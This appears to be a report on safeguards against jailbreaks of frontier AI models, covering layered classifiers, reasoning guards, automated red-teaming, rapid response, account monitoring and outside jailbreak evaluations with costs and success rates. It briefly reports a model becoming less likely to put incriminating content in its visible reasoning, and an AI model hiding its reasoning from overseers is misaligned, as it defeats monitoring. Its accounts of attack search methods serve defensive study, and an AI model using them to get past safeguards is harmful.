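In Wang and colleagues' results for one set of 100 attacks on GPT-4, the unprotected model answered 33, a GPT-4 judge with the direct instruction missed 11, and 10 attacks got past both. If the failures were unrelated, only about 4 would have done so (33% × 11% = 3.6%). Instead, the judge missed 10 of the 33 attacks that worked on the model and only 1 of the other 67. Some of the overlap may come from requests so mild that neither model objected, but multiplying the two failure rates clearly underestimates how many attacks get past both layers here.

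One remedy is to make the layers fail in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, for biology, the company trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Wang and colleagues combined two shadow models, one with the direct instruction and one with the intent instruction, and blocked a prompt if either flagged it. For GPT-3.5, this brought the average attack success rate down to about 8%, compared with 15% for the direct instruction alone and 13% for the intent instruction alone. Both shadow models started from the same Llama 2 model, so even a difference in instructions and training labels helped. The drawback is more false positives, since either model can block a harmless prompt.

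When layers have different weaknesses, one layer can also end up providing nearly all the protection. The small shadow models were trained only on English prompts, and with the direct instruction one of them missed 72% of harmful requests in Bengali. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to only 7.6% of those requests without any judge, and adding the shadow model as a judge lowered this to 6.0%. The shadow model would have given little help to a protected model that was equally weak in Bengali.

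### Judges that read a written policy

A policy-reading guard takes its rules as part of its input, so changing a rule doesn't require making new examples and retraining, as it does with an ordinary classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models of this kind. They read a policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict with the reasoning. A gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, then rewrite the policy the next day if it flagged harmless jokes.

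OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, with 120 billion parameters, scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was adapted from. Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%. These scores look low partly because the test is strict. If a model judges each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 47% of the time.

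OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is more flexible because it reads the policy. A developer therefore has good reason to train a dedicated classifier for a stable, well-understood danger such as chemical weapons. Reading the policy is more useful when a threat is new and examples are scarce.

Reasoning also takes time. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guard models took 0.019 seconds to return a verdict without reasoning, about 0.026 seconds with reasoning limited to one sentence, and about 0.051 seconds with unrestricted reasoning. Longer reasoning brought little extra benefit, so one sentence looks like a good compromise. *LPG* (2026) found a much larger slowdown, more than tenfold, and proposes keeping the intermediate steps in the model's internal states instead of writing them out.

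The extra time can improve a guard substantially. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a guard on 127,000 examples with written reasoning. Across 13 benchmarks, it beat a Llama Guard 3 model of the same size by an average of about 21% on the F1 score, which is high only if a guard both catches most harmful content and raises few false alarms.

A guard model that follows written instructions may also follow the attacker's, since it has to read text that the attacker wrote. OpenAI ran tests in which a user's message tried to make the model produce a phrase that its instructions prohibited. In one test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51% of attempts, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. The safeguard models tended to do worse, and OpenAI does not know why. The results suggest that training a model to judge content doesn't automatically make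 it harder to manipulate. They don't measure how often an attacker could reverse a verdict, because the tests used the safeguard models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI reduces the compute needed for reasoning by using a cascade. In the system it deployed with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Some of them read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do. If any classifier flags the conversation, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard assigns the reply to a category in a detailed taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks the reply if that category is high-risk.

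For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the model's activations while it answers. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while another check examines it. The output then resumes or stops for good. If the first check raises a false alarm, the user only has to wait briefly.

Because the topic check is separate from the judgement about harm, OpenAI can edit the policy that the reasoning model applies without retraining the topic classifiers. The company often launches a product with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns how people use it.

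This uses much more computation than Anthropic's final system, which added about 1% to the computation needed to run the protected model. In some of its launches up to October 2025, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computation to safety reasoning. That figure also covers other products, including image and video generation, so it doesn't measure the computation used to stop jailbreaks alone.

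There is less evidence for the monitor's accuracy than for its design. OpenAI reports that, on a test set of borderline cases, past investigations and artificial examples, the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one used for GPT-5.5. As in any cascade, later stages can't correct a miss by the first. The reasoning model's separate training may reduce the errors it shares with Astra but not eliminate them, because both are language models made by OpenAI.

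### Training the model to reason about the rules

A developer can also improve the protected model itself. Ordinary refusal training shows a model which requests to decline and leaves it to infer why. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. This can help when, for example, a user asks how a toxin affects blood pressure and adds an elaborate story about why the usual limits don't apply. The examples used in refusal training may include nothing like that story, but a model trained on the policy can reason about what the answer would enable and whether the story changes that.

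OpenAI credits the method with making its reasoning models safer in several respects than earlier models that did not reason. By 2026, the company routinely trained its models to reason about policy, and newer gains came from adding adversarial training, in which the model practises on jailbreak attempts. The results for the GPT-6 family therefore reflect both methods, without showing how much each contributed.

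The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each model refused without help from classifiers or monitors. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
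| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exaggerates the progress, because the attackers designed these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The test was more likely to include a prompt if it had beaten the old model, but no prompts were chosen for beating Astra.

Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes the results stronger evidence in Astra's favour. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if every failure involved the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused about 95% of that attacker's prompts. The same worst-case calculation for cybersecurity gives 83%. Astra therefore learned something that carries over to at least one new attacker, though an attacker built by the same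 company may resemble the ones it trained against.

Some of the improvement may simply come from the models refusing more readily, as OpenAI suspects of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three new models. Over a broad range of subjects, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer legitimate ones, but in biology it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless test requests, up from 1.1%.

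Reasoning can't supply facts that the model lacks, such as whether a user has permission to test a company's network. A developer also can't rely on the written reasoning to show how the model reached its decision. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

### Using AI to find jailbreaks first

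Adversarial training needs many attacks, and human red-teamers produce them slowly. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to automate the work. One language model wrote test questions for another, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies.

Current systems use AI to find and fix weaknesses in a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the protected model replies, and a judge model scores how much prohibited help the reply contains. Developers train the attacker to write prompts that earn high scores. They then train the protected model to refuse the successful prompts, or train a classifier to catch them, and run the attacker against the improved system.

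OpenAI's attacker is an internal system called GPT-Red. It sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again, dropping attacks that fail and developing promising ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI introduced it as a way to find prompt injections, but also used it to write jailbreak prompts for the tests in the table above.

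An automated red-teamer rewarded only for successful attacks will keep rewording the first trick that works, and training the defended model on those attacks will fix only one weakness. Rewarding only novelty doesn't solve the problem, because random text also counts as novel. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes both failures in earlier automated red-teamers, which tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that didn't work.

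A simple reward that avoids both problems multiplies the two qualities:

reward = success × novelty

The attacker's reward is success multiplied by novelty, each scored from 0 to 1. A familiar trick that nearly always works might earn 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while a new approach that works less often earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Gibberish earns 0 × 1 = 0. If the two scores were added instead, the attacker would earn more for gibberish (1) than for the familiar trick (0.95).

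Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a more elaborate version of this idea in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first proposes many different attack goals and writes a way to score success at each one. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at a goal and gets a higher reward for an attempt that differs from its earlier ones. Separating the goals from the attacks varies both what the attacker tries to obtain and how it tries.

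The order of training matters too. If a developer trains an attacker against a fixed defender, then a defender against a fixed attacker, each may learn to beat only that opponent. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) instead trains a single model continuously in both roles, alternating between them in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side can then adapt to a fixed opponent, but the model never practises defending against attacks it can't generate itself.

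Automated red-teaming now uses a great deal of computation. For GPT-6 Astra, one part of the work took the equivalent of running a single Nvidia A100 chip for about 200,000 hours, or 23 years, and OpenAI counted only the computation used by the model under attack. The attackers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find than for an outsider. Cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer led to working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. However, the search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them before continuing the tests.

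Even so, the judge's errors limit what the loop can learn. If the judge scores a vague, useless reply as harmful, the attacker will learn to elicit vague replies, and if it misses a dangerous answer, the attacker will move away from a real weakness. Expert judgement is therefore still important in fields such as biology, where it takes training to tell a working procedure from one that only looks plausible. OpenAI thinks any deep-learning model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

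### Repairing the safeguards after release

If some jailbreaks will always get through, defence also depends on how quickly developers respond to them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a system could block a whole family of attacks after its developer had seen only a few examples.

Their method uses a language model to summarise the strategy of an observed jailbreak and write similar attacks with different harmful goals. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. They then retrained a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on the results and harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate close to its original level.

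The tests covered six attack strategies and three protected models, including GPT-4o. After the guard had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, which the researchers had kept out of training, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Out of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would previously have succeeded, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 using altered versions would still get through.

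The generated examples account for much of this. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants, the rate was about 1.3%. Which model wrote the variants mattered less, though using the strongest instead of the weakest cut the remaining successes by about 40%.

The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. These rules stopped familiar attacks very well but deteriorated much more on altered ones. Like the lists of forbidden words in the first section, they depend on surface features that an attacker can change. Retraining the guard gave the best protection on both tests and raised refusals of harmless prompts the least. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal result makes retraining look somewhat better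 than it is, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat.

"Altered" here means a variation on a strategy the guard has already seen, so the experiment doesn't show that a guard trained on six strategies would stop a seventh. Peng and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who knows how the repair works could design attacks that are hard to generalise from.

The bigger uncertainty is how long a jailbreak stays useful before the developer blocks it. The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, but it doesn't measure how long that takes. If a company needs two days to notice a jailbreak and one to retrain the guard, someone who needs months of help with a weapon would have to find another technique after three days, but someone who needs a single answer would already have it. Rapid response therefore works best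 against misuse that takes many exchanges, and it is a poor substitute for strong safeguards where one reply could do serious harm.

Developers can respond to jailbreaks sooner by paying people to report them and by keeping staff ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a rapid-response programme that runs around the clock. But an attacker who wants to keep using a jailbreak won't report it, so the developer also has to look for signs of misuse in its own traffic.

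### Monitoring accounts over time

Persistent probing can show up in an account's history even if every message falls below the threshold for blocking.

A detector far too inaccurate to block individual messages can still be very good at choosing which accounts to review. Suppose a sensitive detector flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages and 20% of an attacker's. One flag is weak evidence that the sender is an attacker, but over 100 messages the ordinary user will receive about one flag and the attacker about 20. If the flags are independent and the developer reviews every account with at least ten, it will catch 99.8% of such attackers and review fewer than one in ten million ordinary users.

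In practice, the flags are not independent. A virologist or a professional security tester may trigger the detector repeatedly for legitimate reasons, and the number of flags alone can't distinguish them from an attacker. This is why OpenAI calls action against accounts a "coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm.

OpenAI's system responds in steps. An account that reaches a defined level of risk may get a more thorough automated review, and sometimes a human one. The review checks for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. The company may then apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for its programme for vetted researchers, restrict access to the model's most dangerous abilities or ban the account.

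An account's history can also change how GPT-6 Astra itself behaves. OpenAI trained the model with a second, more cautious boundary for refusals, which it switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI also gives its monitors more of those users' earlier conversations. This lets it be stricter with users it suspects without imposing the same limits on everyone, but a mistaken risk rating will affect many of a user's later requests.

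The method depends on knowing which messages belong together. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and all their requests may arrive under that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

An attacker can try to hide the connection between requests by spreading them over several accounts. OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats includes users who combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". To catch them, a developer has to link the accounts through other evidence or recognise that separate, ordinary-looking requests are parts of one task. OpenAI gives no error rates for its account-level enforcement, so there is much less evidence about how well it works than about how well retraining guards works.

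## How well do the defences hold up when outsiders test them?

Most of the results so far come from companies and researchers testing their own defences. Outside testers can run the same attacks on several companies' models, and they have less reason to stop when the results look good. Two of the most important are FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard mentioned in the first section, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with developers to attack their models, sometimes before release.

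FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and for pre-release versions of GPT-5.6. Both findings can be right, because FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks while AISI's experts could change theirs until something worked.

### What a failed attack shows

A test that uses a fixed set of attacks gives a lower bound on how weak a safeguard is. The safeguard has at least the weaknesses the test found, and it may have many more, because a failed jailbreak shows only that one attack didn't work on one occasion.

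Statistics can sometimes give an upper bound too. If a share p of all attacks of some kind would succeed, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If n random attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of such attacks would work, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 attacks, that limit is about 0.3%. The calculation applies only to the pool from which the tester drew the attacks, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack outside that pool.

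Attackers who adapt to the model's responses are harder to resist. *Proprietary Problems*, a paper from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks that continued over a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally strong against single messages, with attack success rates of 2.2% and 2.7%, but over a conversation the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. For three Amazon models the longer attacks succeeded less often, so a developer can't estimate the conversation rate by applying a standard correction to the single-message rate.

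Automated attacks can also adapt. In February 2026, AISI announced one that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including leading classifiers.

### Success rates, hours and dollars

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, points out that no agreed way exists to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Testers mainly use three measures, and each leaves out something important.

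The attack success rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but an average can hide the weaknesses that matter most. Suppose a tester tries 100 techniques on 100 prohibited requests each, and 3% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. Every technique could have worked on three requests, or three techniques could have worked on all 100 requests while the other 97 never worked. In the second case, an attacker has three universal jailbreaks.

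A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything. To prevent this, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index on 1 December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a starting point. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and the company plans to add more sophisticated attacks later.

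AISI measures how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, because the expert can learn from failures. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI attacks models, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in a talk for FAR.AI, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The result depends on who the expert is, what they already know, how lucky they are and the year of the test. If attackers' tools improve as fast as the safeguards, the hours needed will stay the same even though the safeguards have become much harder for an ordinary user to get past.

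FAR.AI estimates the cost of an attack in dollars, which makes models easy to compare. The estimate covers the fees for using the model but not the labour of building the attack software, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has. A real attacker who sent hundreds of plainly dangerous requests might also lose their account before finishing.

None of these measures reflects how much damage a jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity rating to help with this, and Ferreira likens it to CVSS, a widely used scale for rating software flaws.

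### How FAR.AI tested four flagship models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

The testers used 360 prohibited requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed for realism and harmfulness. The other half were less technical and made the harmful purpose plain.

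Testing every combination on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one field.

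The last column of the results table shows how many of the 360 requests a model answered at least once when the researchers made each request ten times without a jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search | Requests answered without a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
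| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |

Plain questions alone would have made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe, since each answered one request in 360, but they performed very differently under attack. Testers also found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the strong results weren't limited to the newest models.

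The expert made a large difference where the safeguards were already weak. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The two methods gave very similar results about which models and fields were weakest. Random search can therefore locate weak safeguards with little effort, but it greatly underestimates how easily a skilled person could get past them.

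Biology was the exception, as random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. The technical paper gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field, and reports none that worked in biology. This doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested".

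### How much does a jailbreak really cost?

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole search must have cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding one and stopping. Their imagined attacker tries combinations one at a time, checks each on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. Roughly,

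cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before success

The researchers increase the estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. By this method, a universal jailbreak in fields other than biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. An attacker who skipped the quick check and fully tested every combination would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

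The ranking of models by cost to jailbreak is much more reliable than the cost estimates themselves. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest when the researchers varied their assumptions. The ranking of fields is less stable. For Grok, cyberattacks were the cheapest field by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable fields by the second method, at $206.

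The figure of over $14,000 for the two strongest models is a lower bound, which FAR.AI estimated without finding a jailbreak. It used the rule of three: if none of 1,000 random combinations works, then probably fewer than three in 1,000 would, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before finding one. Timm and colleagues give the same bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every field, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it can't be used to tell which of these safeguards is stronger. The bound also depends on the size of the search, and a search ten times as large that still found nothing would have given a bound about ten times as high for the same models.

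FAR.AI argues that attackers can choose which model to use, so the least protected model that can do a task largely determines how safe everyone is. On this view, Anthropic's classifiers do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for about $100. The argument is convincing for tasks that both Grok and Anthropic's models can do. For tasks that only the most capable models can do, AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that strong safeguards on those models still delay attackers. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available.

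### What the leaderboard leaves open

In its announcement, FAR.AI reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran", but cautions that this doesn't certify them as secure. The biggest omission was attacks that repeatedly adjust themselves to a particular model, which Timm and colleagues excluded because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. This makes the test least informative about the models that did best, since, as they note, these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

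A technique that worked on 53 of the 72 requests in a field would fall below the threshold to count as universal, but it would still be very useful to an attacker. The researchers tested only chat responses, so the results don't cover agents, which can carry out long tasks with software tools.

An automated grader decided whether each attack had worked. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If it missed a third of the successes of every technique, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. This makes the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that FAR.AI overlooked one, because the error rate probably varies between techniques.

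Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's mistakes don't affect the comparison between models. That is likely to be true of Grok and Gemini, where the grader missed similar shares of jailbreaks. Nobody knows whether it holds for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because their 200 hand-checked responses contained no true jailbreaks for the grader to miss. Finding none is good evidence that successes were rare, and by the rule of three the true rate for the two models together was probably below 1.5%.

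FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. In Anthropic's earlier tests, some jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at answering science questions, which would make those jailbreaks less useful to an attacker. But Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 which found that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse.

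### What AISI's experts found

AISI's attackers use whatever methods work to get past a system's safeguards, and they check the quality of the answers they get. By December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. AISI reports that these jailbreaks reliably obtained prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

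Experts needed more time than before to jailbreak models, at least the best-defended ones. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier model. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took experts over seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

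Seven hours is an improvement, but it is still only a working day for one expert. The comparison also covers just two models, and the first result was partly due to a working attack already being available. If someone had published the second jailbreak, the next attacker might have needed only minutes.

Results from 2026 don't show this trend continuing steadily. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI did not verify the final fix. FAR.AI's later tests of GPT-5.5 can't show whether the fix worked, because they used a different set of attacks.

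OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release. This suggests that there were many weaknesses, even if OpenAI repaired the known ones during testing. The released model may not have had the same weaknesses. FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the contrast with AISI's results shows how much the choice of attacker can affect a result.

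Claude Fable 5 has the best record of these models. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of red-teaming before release, and AISI made only partial progress towards one. If bounty hunters discovered universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the rule of three would put that rate below about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, though the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.5 if they were better than the typical bounty hunter.

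The bounty should not be treated as proof of security. Cunningham and colleagues' results showed that experts outside a bounty programme can find universal jailbreaks that its participants miss. AISI made partial progress, and an attacker with more time might finish the work. A search for universal jailbreaks can also overlook more limited ones. Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June.

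### Robustness depends on investment more than capability

Some researchers once expected jailbreaks to become less of a problem as models became more intelligent, because a smarter model would recognise attempts to trick it. Davies argues that the improvement has instead come mainly from companies' investment in defences, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks.

AISI and Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people attacked many models in a range of situations. AISI compared how well each model resisted with its score on the GPQA science benchmark. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

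The low R² doesn't by itself show that investment explains the other 90%, because AISI had no measure of what each company spent. Comparing subjects within a single model is more persuasive, because the model's overall capability can't explain a difference between them. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, which its developer had worked hard to prevent, and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

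FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked plain requests before the model generated any answer, which is roughly what an input classifier does. The table averages their two sets of requests and marks the fields in which random search found a universal jailbreak.

| Field | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
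| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1%, jailbroken | 39%, jailbroken |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0%, jailbroken | 6%, jailbroken |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0%, jailbroken | 0%, jailbroken |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0%, jailbroken | 0%, jailbroken |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted attacks in biology, where their systems blocked most requests at the outset, but failed in the other four fields, where they blocked far fewer. Random search found no universal jailbreak for any system in a field where that system blocked more than 39% of plain requests. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks in chemistry even though its system blocked only about 1% of requests at the outset, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

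A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. Timm and colleagues found that the number of universal jailbreaks for biology in the expert's set fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, however, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. AISI suggests that extra capability can create a weakness if the model can interpret something that its less capable monitor cannot.

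Capability still matters. In Cisco's tests, attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded about 45 percentage points less often when Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode was on. Methods such as deliberative alignment also need a model that can reason well about a policy. Greater capability seems to help developers make better defences, but they still have to build and test them.

If Davies is right, the weak results for some models are largely a matter of choice. FAR.AI agrees, arguing that publicly described defences already exist for every kind of weakness it found. This is encouraging as far as the attacks on its leaderboard go, but it doesn't mean that money can stop every jailbreak. Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" because determined attackers will keep improving too.

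### Models released since September 2026

Outside experts have done less public testing of the newest models, but several results appeared in November and December 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmarks, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 2.3% of the time against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3% and 6.2%. In both fields, attempts succeeded less often against GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results appear in the first section, than against either of these models.

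Gray Swan also held a public contest from 16 to 27 November, with 24 models whose names it hid from participants. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing in 11.4%. Models still differed widely, as FAR.AI had found in July, although the two tests covered different models.

These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak. A model that fails in 3% of attempts might have a universal jailbreak that a good attacker could find in an afternoon, or none that anyone could find in a month.

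The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's layers of defence separately before the model's release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the complete system refused every request on a task about evading screening throughout the assessment. With the outer classifiers switched off, however, an early version of the model rarely refused. Testing only the complete system would have missed this weakness, leaving the classifiers as the only protection against such requests.

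SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. This shows that outside testing can improve a model when it happens early enough for the developer to act on the findings. But the test covered only refusals on one task, so it doesn't establish that the updated model would resist jailbreaks.

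Results can also become outdated, because developers can adjust safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio now regularly repeats a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' scores were stable between 6 October and 5 November. The exception was an Anthropic model that suddenly went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%.

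## What do these defences cost legitimate users?

As the first section showed, attacks are so rare that most of the requests a safeguard blocks are harmless. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges and its safeguards block 0.05% of them, the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system. That comes to 5,000 blocked exchanges. The number of real attacks has to be a guess, so assume there are 100 and the safeguards catch 95. Then

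correct blocks ÷ all blocks = 95 ÷ 5,000 = 1.9%

and the other 4,905 blocks stop people who were doing nothing wrong.

Different guesses change the percentage, but even with ten times as many attacks and the same share caught, only 19% of blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct in the original example, the system could wrongly block only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

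False positives fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. If they fell evenly on everyone, a person who sends 20 messages a day would run into one about every 100 days, which would hardly matter. But if 1% of the exchanges came from security professionals and biologists, and all the false positives fell on them, the safeguards would block about one in 20 of their messages, or about one a day for someone who sends 20.

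### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepts more of these errors by giving its classifiers a safety margin. Suppose a classifier usually scores dangerous requests at about 70 out of 100 but occasionally scores one at 50. A threshold of 60 would let that request through, so the developer sets the threshold at 45, which also blocks harmless requests scoring between 45 and 60.

Where the margin falls depends on what the developer wants to block. In July 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories and explained how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each one.

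| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
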